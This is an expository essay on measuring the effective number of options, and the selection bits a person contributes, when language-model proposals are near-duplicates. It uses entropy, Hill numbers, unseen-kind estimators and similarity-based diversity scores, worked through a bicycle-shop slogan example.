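# The effective number of options when AI proposals are near-duplicates

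## What picking one of k options contributes

Suppose the owner of a bicycle repair shop asks a language model for ten slogans and picks one. The model wrote the slogans, and the owner contributed the choice among them. Writers on AI often measure that choice in bits, the unit of information theory, and usually count one pick out of ten as log2 10, or about 3.3 bits. This calculation treats the slogans as ten different options. Language models often repeat a few ideas in different words, and picking from such a list of ten contributes less than 3.3 bits.

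The *option set* is the set of proposals the person sees, and the *nominal number*, k, is the number of proposals in it, counting repeats. Options that are equivalent for the purpose at hand form a *kind*. *Near-duplicates* differ in wording or detail but belong to the same kind. *Selection bits* are what a pick contributes, in base-two logarithms. More than one measure has this name, and they can give different values for the same pick.

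### Bits and logarithms

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. One answer can identify one of two options, two answers can identify one of four, and three can identify one of eight. Each further question doubles the number of options, so identifying one of k equally likely options takes log2 k bits. For ten options, that is about 3.32 bits, between the three needed for eight options and the four needed for sixteen. The fraction can be understood as an average over several picks. Three picks from ten options have 1,000 possible results, and ten questions can distinguish up to 1,024, so each pick takes about 3.33 questions on average.

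Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, used this logarithm for a message chosen from a finite set, "all choices being equally likely", and took the word *bit* from J. W. Tukey. He left out meaning as irrelevant to the engineering problem. A telegraph has to deliver the exact wording even if another wording would mean the same, but sameness of meaning matters a good deal to the shop owner. Shannon also noted that a teletype with 32 symbols can send five bits per symbol, but that this is a maximum rate, which the actual source of messages may not reach. Likewise, log2 k bits is the most that picking one of k options can contribute.

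Now suppose the ten slogans are rewordings of two ideas, five of each. Naming the exact slogan still takes 3.32 bits, of which 1 bit (log2 2) identifies the idea and 2.32 bits (log2 5) identify the wording. If the owner cares only about the idea, the pick contributes 1 bit. The nominal number of options is ten, but the *effective number* is two, meaning that the set is as diverse as two equally common, wholly different options. If nine slogans shared one idea and only one expressed the other, the effective number would depend on how much weight rarer ideas get. Hill numbers are a family of measures that covers the different choices of weight.

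### How a model comes to repeat itself

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called *temperature* flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the draw. Shannon had already described sources that produce text one symbol at a time, with each symbol's probability depending on the ones before it, and he made imitation English from tables of letter frequencies. Because each draw is random, the same prompt can lead to many different texts. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, called models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 "multiverse generators" and built a writing interface around the idea.

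Random draws do not guarantee variety, though. If 90 percent of the slogans a model would produce for this shop are about fast service, ten independent draws will all be about fast service roughly 35 percent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). In those cases, the owner has no choice of idea.

Training partly determines how lopsided the probabilities are. A *base model* has learned only to predict text. Developers usually then apply *post-training*, which teaches the model to follow instructions and give answers that people or automated systems judge to be good. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and the developers adjust the model so that answers like the preferred ones become more probable. *Mode collapse* occurs when a model's outputs concentrate on a few typical answers even though many would be acceptable.

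The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Generative AI mode collapse*, describes mode collapse as a side effect of RLHF and similar tuning, with examples such as models that steer unrhymed poems towards rhyme or cannot produce random numbers. Gwern explains that it persists because tuning often makes the default answer much better, and someone who looks at one answer at a time sees that improvement but not the loss of variety across many outputs. This loss directly affects someone choosing from a list. Gwern also calls temperature "useless" as a remedy, because the distribution stays the same at every setting. The page offers no measurements to support this strong claim, and its examples come from the period of Claude 2 and 3. *The Compleat Cybornaut*, a guide to working closely with language models, complains more mildly that RLHF severely limits the unconstrained creativity that a human steerer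 draws on.

### Four cases of repetition

"Repetition" covers several situations, and a pick contributes something different in each. Say the list contains the slogan "Back on the road by noon".

If an option appears again further down in the same words, a program can find the copy by comparing characters. Choosing between the two contributes nothing on any measure, since the sign comes out the same.

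"On the road again by noon" is a paraphrase, so choosing between it and the original settles the wording. An owner who will paint the line on the window as it stands may care about its rhythm, but for an owner who only wants a theme to give a copywriter, the two are near-duplicates.

"Why walk home tonight?" also promises a quick repair, but it is phrased as a question and shares hardly a word with the earlier slogan. A comparison of characters would rate the two as far apart. Most readers would see the same selling point in both, though someone who wanted a slogan that teases the customer might count them as two kinds.

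Two options can also express different ideas that the chooser values equally. "We repair what others replace" offers thrift and the first slogan offers speed, so they share neither wording nor idea. But if the owner would be just as happy with either, the owner gains nothing by choosing between them and could flip a coin. Naming the pick still takes a full bit, because Shannon's measure does not depend on how much the owner values each option.

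### Selection as optimization

A measure that does have such a place comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from two ingredients, a ranking of the possible outcomes by preference and a way of measuring how much of the outcome space any group of them takes up. For a finite space, counting will do. One counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one reached, divides by the number of all outcomes, and takes the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal:

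selection bits (Yudkowsky's measure) = log2 (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of someone who gets the second best of eight outcomes. This result is in the top two eighths, so it counts as 2 bits. The post also replaces counting outcomes with a default probability distribution, which describes what would have happened without the intervention. Two bits then means that the default chance of doing at least this well was one in four.

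On this measure, a pick from ten slogans counts as 3.32 bits only if the outcome space contains just those ten slogans, each has equal weight, and the owner picks the one they rank above all the others. Equal weights mean the comparison is with someone who picks at random. Picking the second best lowers the figure to 2.32 bits, as does a two-way tie for first place. If the best slogan appears five times in the list, half the list is as good as the pick and the figure is 1 bit. If the owner likes all ten equally, the figure is zero, even though naming the slogan still takes 3.32 bits.

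The default matters just as much. If the owner would otherwise have used the first slogan listed, and the best slogan comes first four times in ten, the same pick contributes only 1.32 bits. The outcome space could also be much larger, such as every 25-character string of letters and spaces. Naming one of these takes about 119 bits, and nearly all are gibberish, so by this standard the model did almost all of the selection before the owner read anything. (Comparing the pick with everything the model might have produced, rather than the ten slogans it did produce, needs a separate formula.) One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right default is "the entire problem". The problem is smaller for a single pick from a visible list, because a blind draw from the same list is a natural baseline, but anyone who reports a number still has to state that baseline.

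The measure also handles near-duplicates badly, because it uses only the order of preference. An owner who has even faint preferences among ten paraphrases and picks the favourite gets the full 3.32 bits, the same as if the other nine had been dreadful. Repetition lowers the score only when the owner ranks options as tied. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to include how much better one outcome is than another. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so a sound measure must not change when someone rescales them. Counting utility upwards from the worst outcome meets that requirement, but then anyone can push the score as low as they like by adding a terrible outcome that never happens. The post ends without a satisfactory measure. For slogans, the practical workaround is to group near-duplicates into kinds and then rank the kinds.

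### How people have counted their own selection

People began to count selection bits in earnest after GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Its users would generate several continuations of a text, keep one and continue from there, and readers could not tell how much of the quality came from the model. Some felt misled when they learned how much selection had gone into a coherent dialogue. The pseudonymous writer Janus therefore often published the number of selection bits with a text. Choosing one of four paragraphs added 2 bits, and choosing the next from another four added 2 more. These are nominal counts, in which each pick adds log2 k bits even if the paragraphs resemble one another.

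They also count only the picks that led to the final text. A writer might reach a decent text after two picks from four options each, look through a hundred alternatives, and return to the first text. Those two picks count as 4 bits, but the writer has also preferred this text to a hundred others, which counts as more than 6.6 bits on Yudkowsky's measure if the alternatives really differed. Readers can still learn from the lower figure that the model could have arrived at this text with very little steering. One reader at the time proposed a stricter scheme in which going back is also an option, so a writer who generates three paragraphs is choosing among four options, which counts as 2 bits.

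A rougher measure is how many samples a person reads for each one worth keeping. With the largest version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, Gwern read 50 to 100 poems to find a good one. With GPT-3 and a well-tuned prompt, about one poem in five was good, and sometimes one in three. In Yudkowsky's terms, with the model's own output as the default, the human contribution fell from around 6 bits a poem to about 2.

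People disagree about how much a person can express through selection alone. Janus published *Language Ex Machina*, an essay that the OpenAI model code-davinci-002 generated while Janus chose among its continuations and made occasional small edits. In the comments, Janus described the content as "very much due to me", despite having written almost none of the words. Another commenter replied that pruning works only if the generated text contains something to find, and that here it contained nothing. Even if that judgment of the essay is wrong, careful selection cannot bring out an idea that none of the options contain.

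Gwern's *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* gives the most explicit tally of the bits a person added to a single picture, a Midjourney illustration of a staring eye in a jar. The prompt contributed under 20 bits. Over 9,000 earlier ratings, which had fitted the image generator to Gwern's taste, contributed about 13, a borrowed style under 9, and some retouching and a final setting about 3. Picking the best of four images, for 5 to 10 rounds at under 2 bits a round, contributed under 20. The total is less than 65 bits. By the same reckoning, someone who types one to three words and takes the first image adds less than 10.

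Gwern calls all these numbers upper bounds, because the choices "are probably substantially predictable". By Shannon's measure, a choice among four images carries log2 4 = 2 bits only when all four are equally likely to win. If an observer who knows Gwern's taste would give one image a 70 percent chance and the others 10 percent each, learning that the likely image won provides only 0.51 bits, and learning that a particular one of the others won provides 3.32. The average is 1.36 bits. By Yudkowsky's measure, a person who reliably picks the best of four different images contributes 2 bits every time, even if everyone predicted the choice.

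Rejecting a picture with mangled hands is so predictable that it reveals almost nothing about Gwern's preferences. *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* estimates that roughly 25 bits, about all that the picking, retouching and final setting contributed, were wasted on samples that a better model would never have produced. Gwern estimates that with a perfect model, fewer than 30 rounds of picking the best of four images would be enough to reach exactly the wanted image from nothing. That would require the four images in each round to divide the remaining possibilities about equally. If they were near-duplicates, picking one would rule out almost none of those possibilities.

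## Counting options with entropy

Suppose the owner of the bicycle shop asks for twenty slogans this time and sorts them by selling point. Sixteen are about quick repairs, two are about saving money, one is about how good the mechanics are and one is about the neighbourhood. The nominal number is 20, and the list contains four kinds with shares of 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. Another owner might sort the slogans into different kinds, but for any given sorting, Shannon entropy and the Hill numbers depend only on the shares.

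Counting the kinds gives 4. A list with five slogans of each kind would also score 4, although it offers a much more balanced choice. The other measures correct for imbalance to different degrees.

### Shannon entropy and its exponential

If the owner put the twenty slogans in a hat and drew one without looking, it would promise a quick repair with probability 0.8. Learning that the draw belongs to a kind with share p provides log2(1/p) bits. That is 0.32 bits for a quick repair, 3.32 for saving money and 4.32 for each of the two remaining kinds. *Shannon entropy*, H, is the average of these figures over many draws:

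H = sum of p × log2(1/p) = (0.8 × 0.32) + (0.1 × 3.32) + 2 × (0.05 × 4.32) = 1.02 bits

*Entropy and diversity* (Jost, 2006) describes entropy as the smallest average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the kind. The average gets this low only when the questions cover many draws at once, as with the 3.32 questions for one of ten options. Asking about one draw at a time takes at least 1.3 questions on average.

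Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of options, here 2^1.02 = 2.03. A random draw from this list is about as uncertain as a draw from two equally common kinds. *The definition and measurement of heterogeneity* notes that this exponential is also called perplexity.

Jost's main argument is that ecologists, who have long used entropy to measure species diversity, should always make this conversion. Sixteen equally common species are twice as diverse as eight in any ordinary sense, but going from eight to sixteen raises entropy only from 3 bits to 4. Entropy measures the uncertainty about which species a sampled animal belongs to. Jost compares treating it as diversity to using a sphere's radius as its volume.

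### Hill numbers

The exponential of entropy belongs to a larger family. The family takes its name from the ecologist Hill, whose *Diversity and Evenness* (1973) presented a continuum of effective numbers of species that differ only in how far they include or ignore the rarer ones. The *Hill number of order q* is

D_q = (sum of p^q)^(1/(1−q))

The formula is undefined at q = 1 because its exponent divides by zero, but as q approaches 1 the formula approaches the exponential of Shannon entropy. As q grows without limit, the formula approaches 1 divided by the largest share. For the twenty slogans, the Hill numbers are 4 at q = 0, 2.03 at q = 1, 1.53 at q = 2 and 1.25 at q = ∞.

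Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity*, explains the family as different ways of averaging rarity. The rarity of a kind is 1/p, so it is 1.25 for a quick repair, 10 for saving money and 20 for each of the single slogans. If each of the twenty slogans is assigned the rarity of its kind, the arithmetic mean of the twenty values is 4, the geometric mean is 2.03, the harmonic mean is 1.53 and the minimum is 1.25. The arithmetic mean is the most sensitive to a few very rare slogans, while the minimum depends only on the most common kind.

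All Hill numbers share a *doubling property*, which Jost credits to Hill. Suppose the model adds a question version of each of the twenty slogans, and the owner counts questions and statements as different kinds. The list now has forty slogans in eight kinds, and every Hill number doubles, to 8, 4.06, 3.05 and 2.5. The entropy rises by exactly 1 bit, as it would for any list after the same change.

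Leinster adapts an example from Jost to show what can go wrong without this property. An oil company plans to destroy the wildlife on 8 of 16 equal islands. No two islands share a species, and each has an effective number of 4 species, so the total would fall from 64 to 32. Entropy would fall from 6 bits to 5, so the company's lawyers can say that 83 percent of the diversity will survive. The islands to be destroyed also have 5 bits, so the environmentalists' lawyers can say that 83 percent will disappear. The Hill numbers give 50 percent either way. *The Hill numbers synthesize and generalize measures of trait polygenicity* (2026), which applies these numbers to genetics, cites a theorem from Leinster's book that only the Hill numbers satisfy both the replication principle, which is the general form of doubling, and five further conditions.

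### What each order is good for

The theorem leaves the choice of q open. Order 0 suits someone who reads the whole list and needs each idea to appear only once. Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, call it an uninformative measure of diversity, which is fair for the large collections of images and simulated molecules they study. The owner, though, reads all twenty slogans and can pick the one about the neighbourhood as easily as any other. But order 0 counts a single stray option as much as sixteen similar ones. Leinster's example is the great apes, which have an order-0 diversity of eight species even though 99.99 percent of individual apes are human. At almost any other order, their diversity is barely above 1.

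Order 1 is the natural choice for counting in bits, because entropy splits into a part for the kind of idea and a part for its wording that add up to the total, even when some kinds are more common than others. Naming one of twenty differently worded slogans takes 4.32 bits, of which 1.02 identify the kind and 3.30 identify the wording. The wording part is the sum of 0.8 × log2 16 for the quick repairs and 0.1 × log2 2 for saving money. Effective numbers multiply instead, so 2.03 kinds times 9.85 wordings makes 20. Jost also argues that only order 1 weighs kinds exactly by their frequency, since lower orders give extra weight to rare kinds and higher orders to common ones.

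The effective number of order 2 is 1 divided by the probability that two slogans drawn at random, with replacement, are of the same kind. For the owner's list that probability is 0.655, so the effective number is 1.53. This makes order 2 a good measure of how repetitive the list will seem to someone who only glances at a couple of entries. Political scientists use the same formula to calculate the effective number of parties in a parliament.

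The number at order ∞ depends only on the largest share, so it shows how much one idea dominates. This helps when the counts of rare kinds are unreliable.

The order can determine which of two lists counts as more diverse. A list with three equally common kinds has an effective number of 3 at every order, so it is less diverse than the owner's list at order 0 (3 against 4) but more diverse at order 1 (3 against 2.03). Such reversals are common in real data. Leinster cites a table of marine life at 16 sites on the Norwegian continental shelf, in which the order changed which site was more diverse for at least 53 of the 120 pairs of sites. Anyone free to choose the order afterwards could often choose which site came out as more diverse, so Leinster recommends plotting the Hill number against the order, q, to show all the orders together.

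### Why entropy is not the chooser's ceiling

A list of ten slogans, nine promising a quick repair and one promising to save money, has an entropy of 0.47 bits and a Shannon effective number (the Hill number of order 1) of 1.38. A pick from this list can still contribute more than 0.47 bits.

Suppose the owner tells a friend that a quick-repair slogan in the window means "open on Sunday" and a money-saving slogan means "closed". If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the owner's pick gives the friend one bit, even if the list contains a hundred quick-repair slogans. The figure of 0.47 describes a blind draw, which would nearly always produce a quick-repair slogan, but the owner can read the list and choose either kind. With K kinds on the list, the choice of kind can carry up to log2 K bits on average, however uneven the shares are.

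The improbability of a particular pick is a separate measure. A blind draw would produce the money-saving slogan one time in ten, so picking it scores log2 10 = 3.32 bits. Picking a quick-repair slogan scores log2(10/9) = 0.15 bits. Yudkowsky's measure gives the same selection bits if the default is a blind draw and the owner prefers whichever kind they picked. Over many blind draws, the average score is the entropy, 0.47 bits. If the owner is equally likely to want either kind and picks accordingly, the average is 1.74 bits. Of this, 1 bit is information about what the owner wanted, and the other 0.74 bits come from the mismatch between the owner's even odds and the list's nine-to-one split.

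| Quantity | Question it answers | Nine and one | Sixteen, two, one and one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds available | How much can the choice of kind carry, at most? | 2 kinds, or 1 bit | 4 kinds, or 2 bits |
| Evenness of the set | How evenly do the options fall into the kinds? | Shannon effective number of 1.38 out of 2 | Shannon effective number of 2.03 out of 4 |
| Improbability of the actual pick | How unlikely was a blind draw to produce this kind? | 0.15 or 3.32 bits | 0.32, 3.32 or 4.32 bits |

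The Shannon effective number still mixes evenness with the number of kinds. Dividing it by the number of kinds gives 0.69 for the list of ten and 0.51 for the list of twenty, so the longer list has more kinds but spreads its slogans less evenly among them. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) follows a tradition that calls the number of categories "variety" and their evenness "balance". It adds "disparity", which is how different the categories are from one another. Hill numbers leave out disparity, so ten species of larch score the same as ten very different trees.

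Evenness is the least useful of the three quantities for crediting the person who picks, because it describes what the model wrote. A low value is still a sign that someone who skims the list may never notice the rarer kinds.

### Estimating the kinds that did not appear

The owner can count the kinds on a visible list exactly. To decide whether to ask for more slogans, however, the owner has to estimate what else the model could write, using the list as a sample. Small samples tend to miss rare kinds. A kind with a 5 percent share is absent from ten independent draws about 60 percent of the time. Calculations that use only the observed shares therefore underestimate, on average, both the number of kinds and the entropy.

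McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, measured this effect in language models. They note that researchers typically draw ten answers per question. They consider a simple model with five kinds of answer, in which the second most common kind is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. The rarest kind then appears 0.88 times on average in ten draws and is missing from about 40 percent of samples. In their experiments, five post-trained models of up to 12 billion parameters answered questions from four datasets, and a program grouped answers that implied each other. On average, the entropy calculated from ten answers was lower than a reference value calculated from a hundred.

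The same problem came up in the 1940s, when the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned from two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya. In *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, Eriksson (2026) recounts how Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a second expedition might find. The common species helped little, since any sample would contain them. Nearly all the evidence about unseen species comes from species seen only once or twice.

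The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next draw brings a new kind is f1/n, where n is the number of draws and f1 is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once. The reason is that if the draws are shuffled, the last one is new only when no other draw shares its kind, which happens with probability f1/n. Two of the owner's twenty slogans make a selling point that no other slogan makes, so the next slogan has roughly a 10 percent chance of bringing a new one. The sample's *coverage*, the chance that the next draw belongs to a kind already on the list, is therefore about 90 percent.

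The statistician Anne Chao's estimator, Chao1, aims at the total number of kinds. It also uses f2, the number of kinds seen exactly twice:

estimated number of kinds = kinds seen + f1² ÷ (2 × f2)

Suppose every rare kind appears λ times in a sample on average, where λ is small. Under the usual model of random counts, the numbers of kinds seen zero times, once and twice are then in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. The number of unseen kinds therefore equals the square of the number seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. If some rare kinds are rarer than others, this formula tends to underestimate the number of unseen kinds, so it gives a lower bound. *Saved in translation*, which applies Chao1 to lost medieval literature, holds that a reliable lower bound is better than an inaccurate point estimate.

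For the owner's list, Chao1 gives 4 + 2²/(2 × 1) = 6 kinds. The formula fails when no kind appears exactly twice, so *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* also gives a bias-corrected version, which replaces the added term with f1(f1 − 1) ÷ (2(f2 + 1)). This version gives 4.5 kinds. With twenty options, one slogan can change the estimate substantially. If the model had written one money-saving slogan instead of two, the corrected estimate would have been 7.

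A related correction by Chao and Shen first multiplies every observed share by the coverage, which leaves some probability for unseen kinds. It then divides each kind's term in the entropy sum by the chance that a kind that common would appear in the sample. For the twenty slogans, this raises the Shannon effective number from 2.03 to 2.60. McCabe and colleagues tested this correction along with their own version, which also uses similarities between the answers. With ten answers per question, their version had the smallest average squared error for every pairing of model and dataset. But the corrected entropy can be much too high. On three questions, it was about ten times the reference value after one model gave a very rare second answer within its first ten tries.

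The owner may care less about how many kinds exist than about how many new ones another batch would bring. Eriksson separates these questions as "how much could one discover?" and "how much will we discover?" A classic formula for the second, the Good–Toulmin estimator, is f1 × r − f2 × r² + f3 × r³ and so on, where r is the size of the new batch relative to the old one. It predicts 0.75 new kinds from ten more slogans but none from twenty more, which is inconsistent because the twenty would include the ten. The number of quick-repair slogans happens to be even, so the formula subtracts that kind, and in such a small sample this is enough to cancel the prediction. Eriksson shows that the estimator is close to the best possible in the worst case when the new batch is no larger than the old. For much larger batches, its errors make it unusable. Other estimators can handle larger batches, but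 without extra assumptions the largest usable r grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed version of Good–Toulmin to estimate how much knowledge language models have not yet expressed, but it projects a hundred times beyond a sample of 100,000 queries, so the result is a rough indication at best.

The basic versions of these methods assume that the draws are independent. Twenty slogans in one reply are not independent, because the earlier slogans influence what the model writes next. Eriksson handles a similar case, packs of trading cards, by assuming that the packs are independent but the cards within a pack need not be. By analogy, the owner should treat each reply as one observation of a set of slogans, and would need several replies to estimate anything.

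The estimates also apply only to the process that produced the sample. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) used Chao's method to estimate how many useful fragments of a prompt their search had missed. They stress that the result covers fragments their own sampling methods had not yet drawn, not those another method might find. Similarly, a new prompt could give the owner selling points that no estimate from the old replies would include.

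Sorting mistakes are especially harmful to these estimates because the estimators depend heavily on kinds that appear once. If the owner files an oddly worded quick-repair slogan as its own kind, f1 rises and so does the estimate of unseen kinds. Even careful classifications can produce different results. Nielsen, Pasarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology*, calculated Hill numbers for British coronavirus samples under two standard systems for naming variants. The two systems gave different levels of diversity and different trends over time.

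## Counting options that resemble one another

Hill numbers treat any two slogans as either the same kind or completely different, but many pairs fall in between. "Back on the road by noon" and "Riding again by lunchtime" share one idea. "Riding again by lunchtime" also has something in common with "Lunch is on us if your bike isn't ready", which in turn resembles "Free lunch with every repair". Each slogan is close to the next, yet the first promises a quick repair and the last a free meal. Someone who sorts these four into kinds has to decide where to divide them, and the count depends on that decision.

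The alternative is to keep the degrees of resemblance by giving each pair of options a *similarity* between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (no difference that matters). A formula then turns the similarities into an effective number of options.

Suppose a list has three slogans. Two are paraphrases with a similarity of 0.9, and the third has a similarity of 0 to both. The nominal number is 3. Sorting the slogans by similarity gives two kinds if the cut-off is 0.9 or lower, but three if it is 0.95. Rao's quadratic entropy, the Leinster–Cobbold diversity and the Vendi Score don't use a cut-off.

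### Rao's quadratic entropy

The simplest approach is to draw two slogans at random, with replacement, and ask how different they are on average. This is Rao's quadratic entropy, named after the statistician C. R. Rao:

Q = sum over all i and j of p_i × p_j × (1 − s_ij)

Here p_i is the share of option i, and s_ij is the similarity between options i and j. Drawing two of the three slogans with replacement gives nine equally likely pairs. Three pairs repeat a slogan (difference 0), two contain both paraphrases (difference 0.1), and four contain a paraphrase and the third slogan (difference 1). The average difference is 4.2 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.47. Machine-learning researchers usually leave out the pairs that repeat a slogan and call the result *mean pairwise distance*, which is 0.7 here.

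Neither figure is an effective number. Ten wholly different slogans have a Q of 0.9 and twenty have a Q of 0.95, so doubling the number of ideas raises Q only slightly. Friedman and Dieng (2023) make the same criticism of average dissimilarity in *The Vendi Score*. The formula 1/(1 − Q) converts Q to an effective number, giving 10 and 20 for those lists and 1.88 for the three slogans. If all similarities are 0 or 1, the result is the Hill number of order 2.

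### The Leinster–Cobbold diversity

In 2012, Leinster and Christina Cobbold extended the whole family of Hill numbers in this way. In place of the share of each kind, they used the average similarity between an option and everything on the list, itself included. This average measures how ordinary the option is:

a_i = sum over j of s_ij × p_j

D_q = (sum of p_i × a_i^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

At order 1 the exponent is again undefined, so we use the limit, which is 2 raised to the average of log2(1/a_i). Each paraphrase has an ordinariness of (1 + 0.9 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.63, and the third slogan has 0.33. The logarithms are 0.66, 0.66 and 1.58. They average 0.97 bits, so the effective number is 1.96. At order 2 the formula is 1 divided by the average ordinariness, which equals 1/(1 − Q).

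At order 1, the effective number of slogans is slightly below the two kinds that sorting gives, even though the paraphrases differ a little, because order 1 takes account of how evenly the slogans are divided between kinds. If the paraphrases were identical, the list would have two kinds with shares of two thirds and one third, and a Shannon effective number of 1.89. The slight difference between them raises this to 1.96. At order 0, which ignores balance, the Leinster–Cobbold diversity is 2.05.

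### The Vendi Score

The Vendi Score starts from the same similarities but combines them differently. Friedman and Dieng write them in a square table K, with a row and a column for each of the n options, and divide every entry by n. They then calculate the table's eigenvalues, λ, and take the exponential of their Shannon entropy:

Vendi Score = 2^(sum of λ × log2(1/λ))

One can picture each slogan as an arrow of length 1, with the similarity of two slogans as the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The paraphrases are nearly parallel, and the third slogan is at right angles to both. The eigenvalues give the share of the arrows' total squared length along each of a set of perpendicular directions. For the three slogans, the shares are 0.633 along the direction the paraphrases have in common, 0.333 along the third slogan's direction, and 0.033 along the direction in which the paraphrases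 differ. Because the shares add up to 1, one can compute their entropy, which is 1.11 bits. The Vendi Score is therefore 2.16.

The Vendi Score also falls to 1.89 if the paraphrases are identical. More generally, Pasarkar and Dieng proved that when options are either identical or completely dissimilar, the non-zero eigenvalues equal each kind's share of the options. They used this result to define a Vendi Score for every order q, which in that case equals the Hill number of the same order. The Leinster–Cobbold diversity has the same property, so the two measures differ only when some options partially resemble one another.

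At order 1, lowering the similarity between the paraphrases from 1 to 0.9 adds 0.27 to the Vendi Score but only 0.07 to the Leinster–Cobbold diversity. The Vendi Score rises more because entropy is sensitive to small shares, and the eigenvalue of 0.033 alone contributes 0.16 bits. At order 2, the Leinster–Cobbold diversity is 1 divided by the average similarity, while the Vendi Score is 1 divided by the average squared similarity. Squaring turns 0.9 into 0.81, so the paraphrases count as more different, and the Vendi Score is 1.95 while the Leinster–Cobbold diversity is 1.88.

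The choice between the Leinster–Cobbold diversity and the Vendi Score matters more when options differ in several ways at once. Suppose slogans can be about speed or thrift, and plain or joking. Two slogans have a similarity of 1 if they match in both respects, 0.5 if they match in one and 0 if they match in neither. One list has two plain slogans about speed and two jokes about thrift. Another has one slogan of each of the four combinations. On both lists, every slogan has an average similarity of 0.5 to the whole list, so the Leinster–Cobbold diversity is 2 at every order. The Vendi Score is 2 for the first list and 2.83 for the second, which most shop owners would also find more varied. Friedman and Dieng make this point with coloured shapes and fault the Leinster–Cobbold diversity for ignoring correlations between features.

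### Embeddings and the meaning of 0.7

People can rate the similarities themselves if the list is short. Ten slogans have 45 pairs, but a hundred have 4,950, so researchers usually leave the job to a program that works with embeddings. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text or an image, so that items the model has learned to regard as alike get similar lists. A small text model in common use, MiniLM, assigns 384 numbers to each sentence. These numbers are the coordinates of an arrow, and the *cosine similarity* of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

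cosine similarity = (sum of the products of matching coordinates) ÷ (length of one arrow × length of the other)

The cosine similarity of two texts is 1 when the vectors representing them point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. Which texts end up close together depends on what the model that produces the vectors learned to recognise. When Su and colleagues encoded Wikipedia sentences with a model trained on writing style, the diversity measures could not detect how varied the subject matter was.

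Ten slogans for the same bicycle repair shop are all short English advertisements on the same subject, and their embeddings reflect these similarities as well as the selling points. A cosine of 0.7 between two slogans therefore does not mean that they share 70 percent of an idea. Researchers have measured cosines of about 0.7 between different ideas. If ten slogans have ten different selling points but every pair has a cosine of 0.7, the measures greatly undercount the options.

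| Measure | Two paraphrases (0.9) and a third slogan | Ten different ideas, every pair at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal number | 3 | 10 |
| Sorting by idea | 2 | 10 |
| Leinster–Cobbold, order 1 | 1.96 | 1.37 |
| Leinster–Cobbold, order 2 | 1.88 | 1.37 |
| Vendi, order 1 | 2.16 | 3.24 |
| Vendi, order 2 | 1.95 | 1.85 |

Each of the ten slogans has an ordinariness of (1 + 9 × 0.7) ÷ 10 = 0.73, so the Leinster–Cobbold diversity is 1/0.73 = 1.37 at every order. The similarity matrix divided by ten has one eigenvalue of 0.73, which reflects what all the slogans have in common, and nine of 0.03, so the Vendi Score is 3.24. The list offers log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits' worth of ideas, but its Vendi Score corresponds to 1.70 bits and its Leinster–Cobbold diversity to 0.45 bits.

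Adding more ideas hardly raises the effective number. With a hundred different ideas at the same pairwise cosine of 0.7, the Vendi Score is 7.2. The Leinster–Cobbold diversity cannot exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43, however long the list is.

Raw cosines can still rank lists correctly. Ten paraphrases with cosines of 0.95 have a Vendi Score of 1.33, compared with 3.24 for ten different ideas. But selection bits depend on the size of the score, and 3.24 undercounts the ten different ideas.

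### Calibrating the similarity

Human judgments are needed to determine which cosine similarities correspond to sameness. Researchers can collect pairs of options of the relevant kind, such as slogans for small shops, and ask people whether the two express the same idea for the purpose at hand. They can then fit a curve that converts each cosine similarity into the proportion of people who would say "same". They need to check the curve on pairs not used to fit it, and it applies only to that embedding model and that kind of text.

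The result is very sensitive to the zero point, the cosine treated as no similarity. If different ideas typically have a cosine of 0.7, rescaling each cosine as (cosine − 0.7) ÷ 0.3 correctly counts the ten ideas as 10. If the zero point is set too low, at 0.6, each pair keeps a similarity of 0.25. The Vendi Score is then 8.3, but the Leinster–Cobbold diversity is only 3.1.

Rescaling works only if the cosines of paraphrases and those of different ideas fall in clearly separate ranges. A question and a statement may express the same promise but have a lower cosine than two statements that express different promises in nearly the same words. Rescaling can't correct this, because it would have to give the pair with the lower cosine the higher score. A program can instead learn to judge sameness from the texts themselves. NoveltyBench, a test of variety in model answers, uses a classifier that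 does this.

Judgements of this kind can leave the Vendi Score undefined. Suppose slogan A counts as the same as B and the same as C, but B and C count as completely different from each other. No three arrows can have those angles between them, and one of the eigenvalues is −0.14. The Vendi Score uses the logarithm of each eigenvalue, and a negative number has no real logarithm. The table of similarities must therefore have no negative eigenvalues, a property mathematicians call *positive semidefinite*. The Leinster–Cobbold formula still gives an answer, here 1.31 at order 1, because it only averages the similarities.

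### One set of websites, many effective numbers

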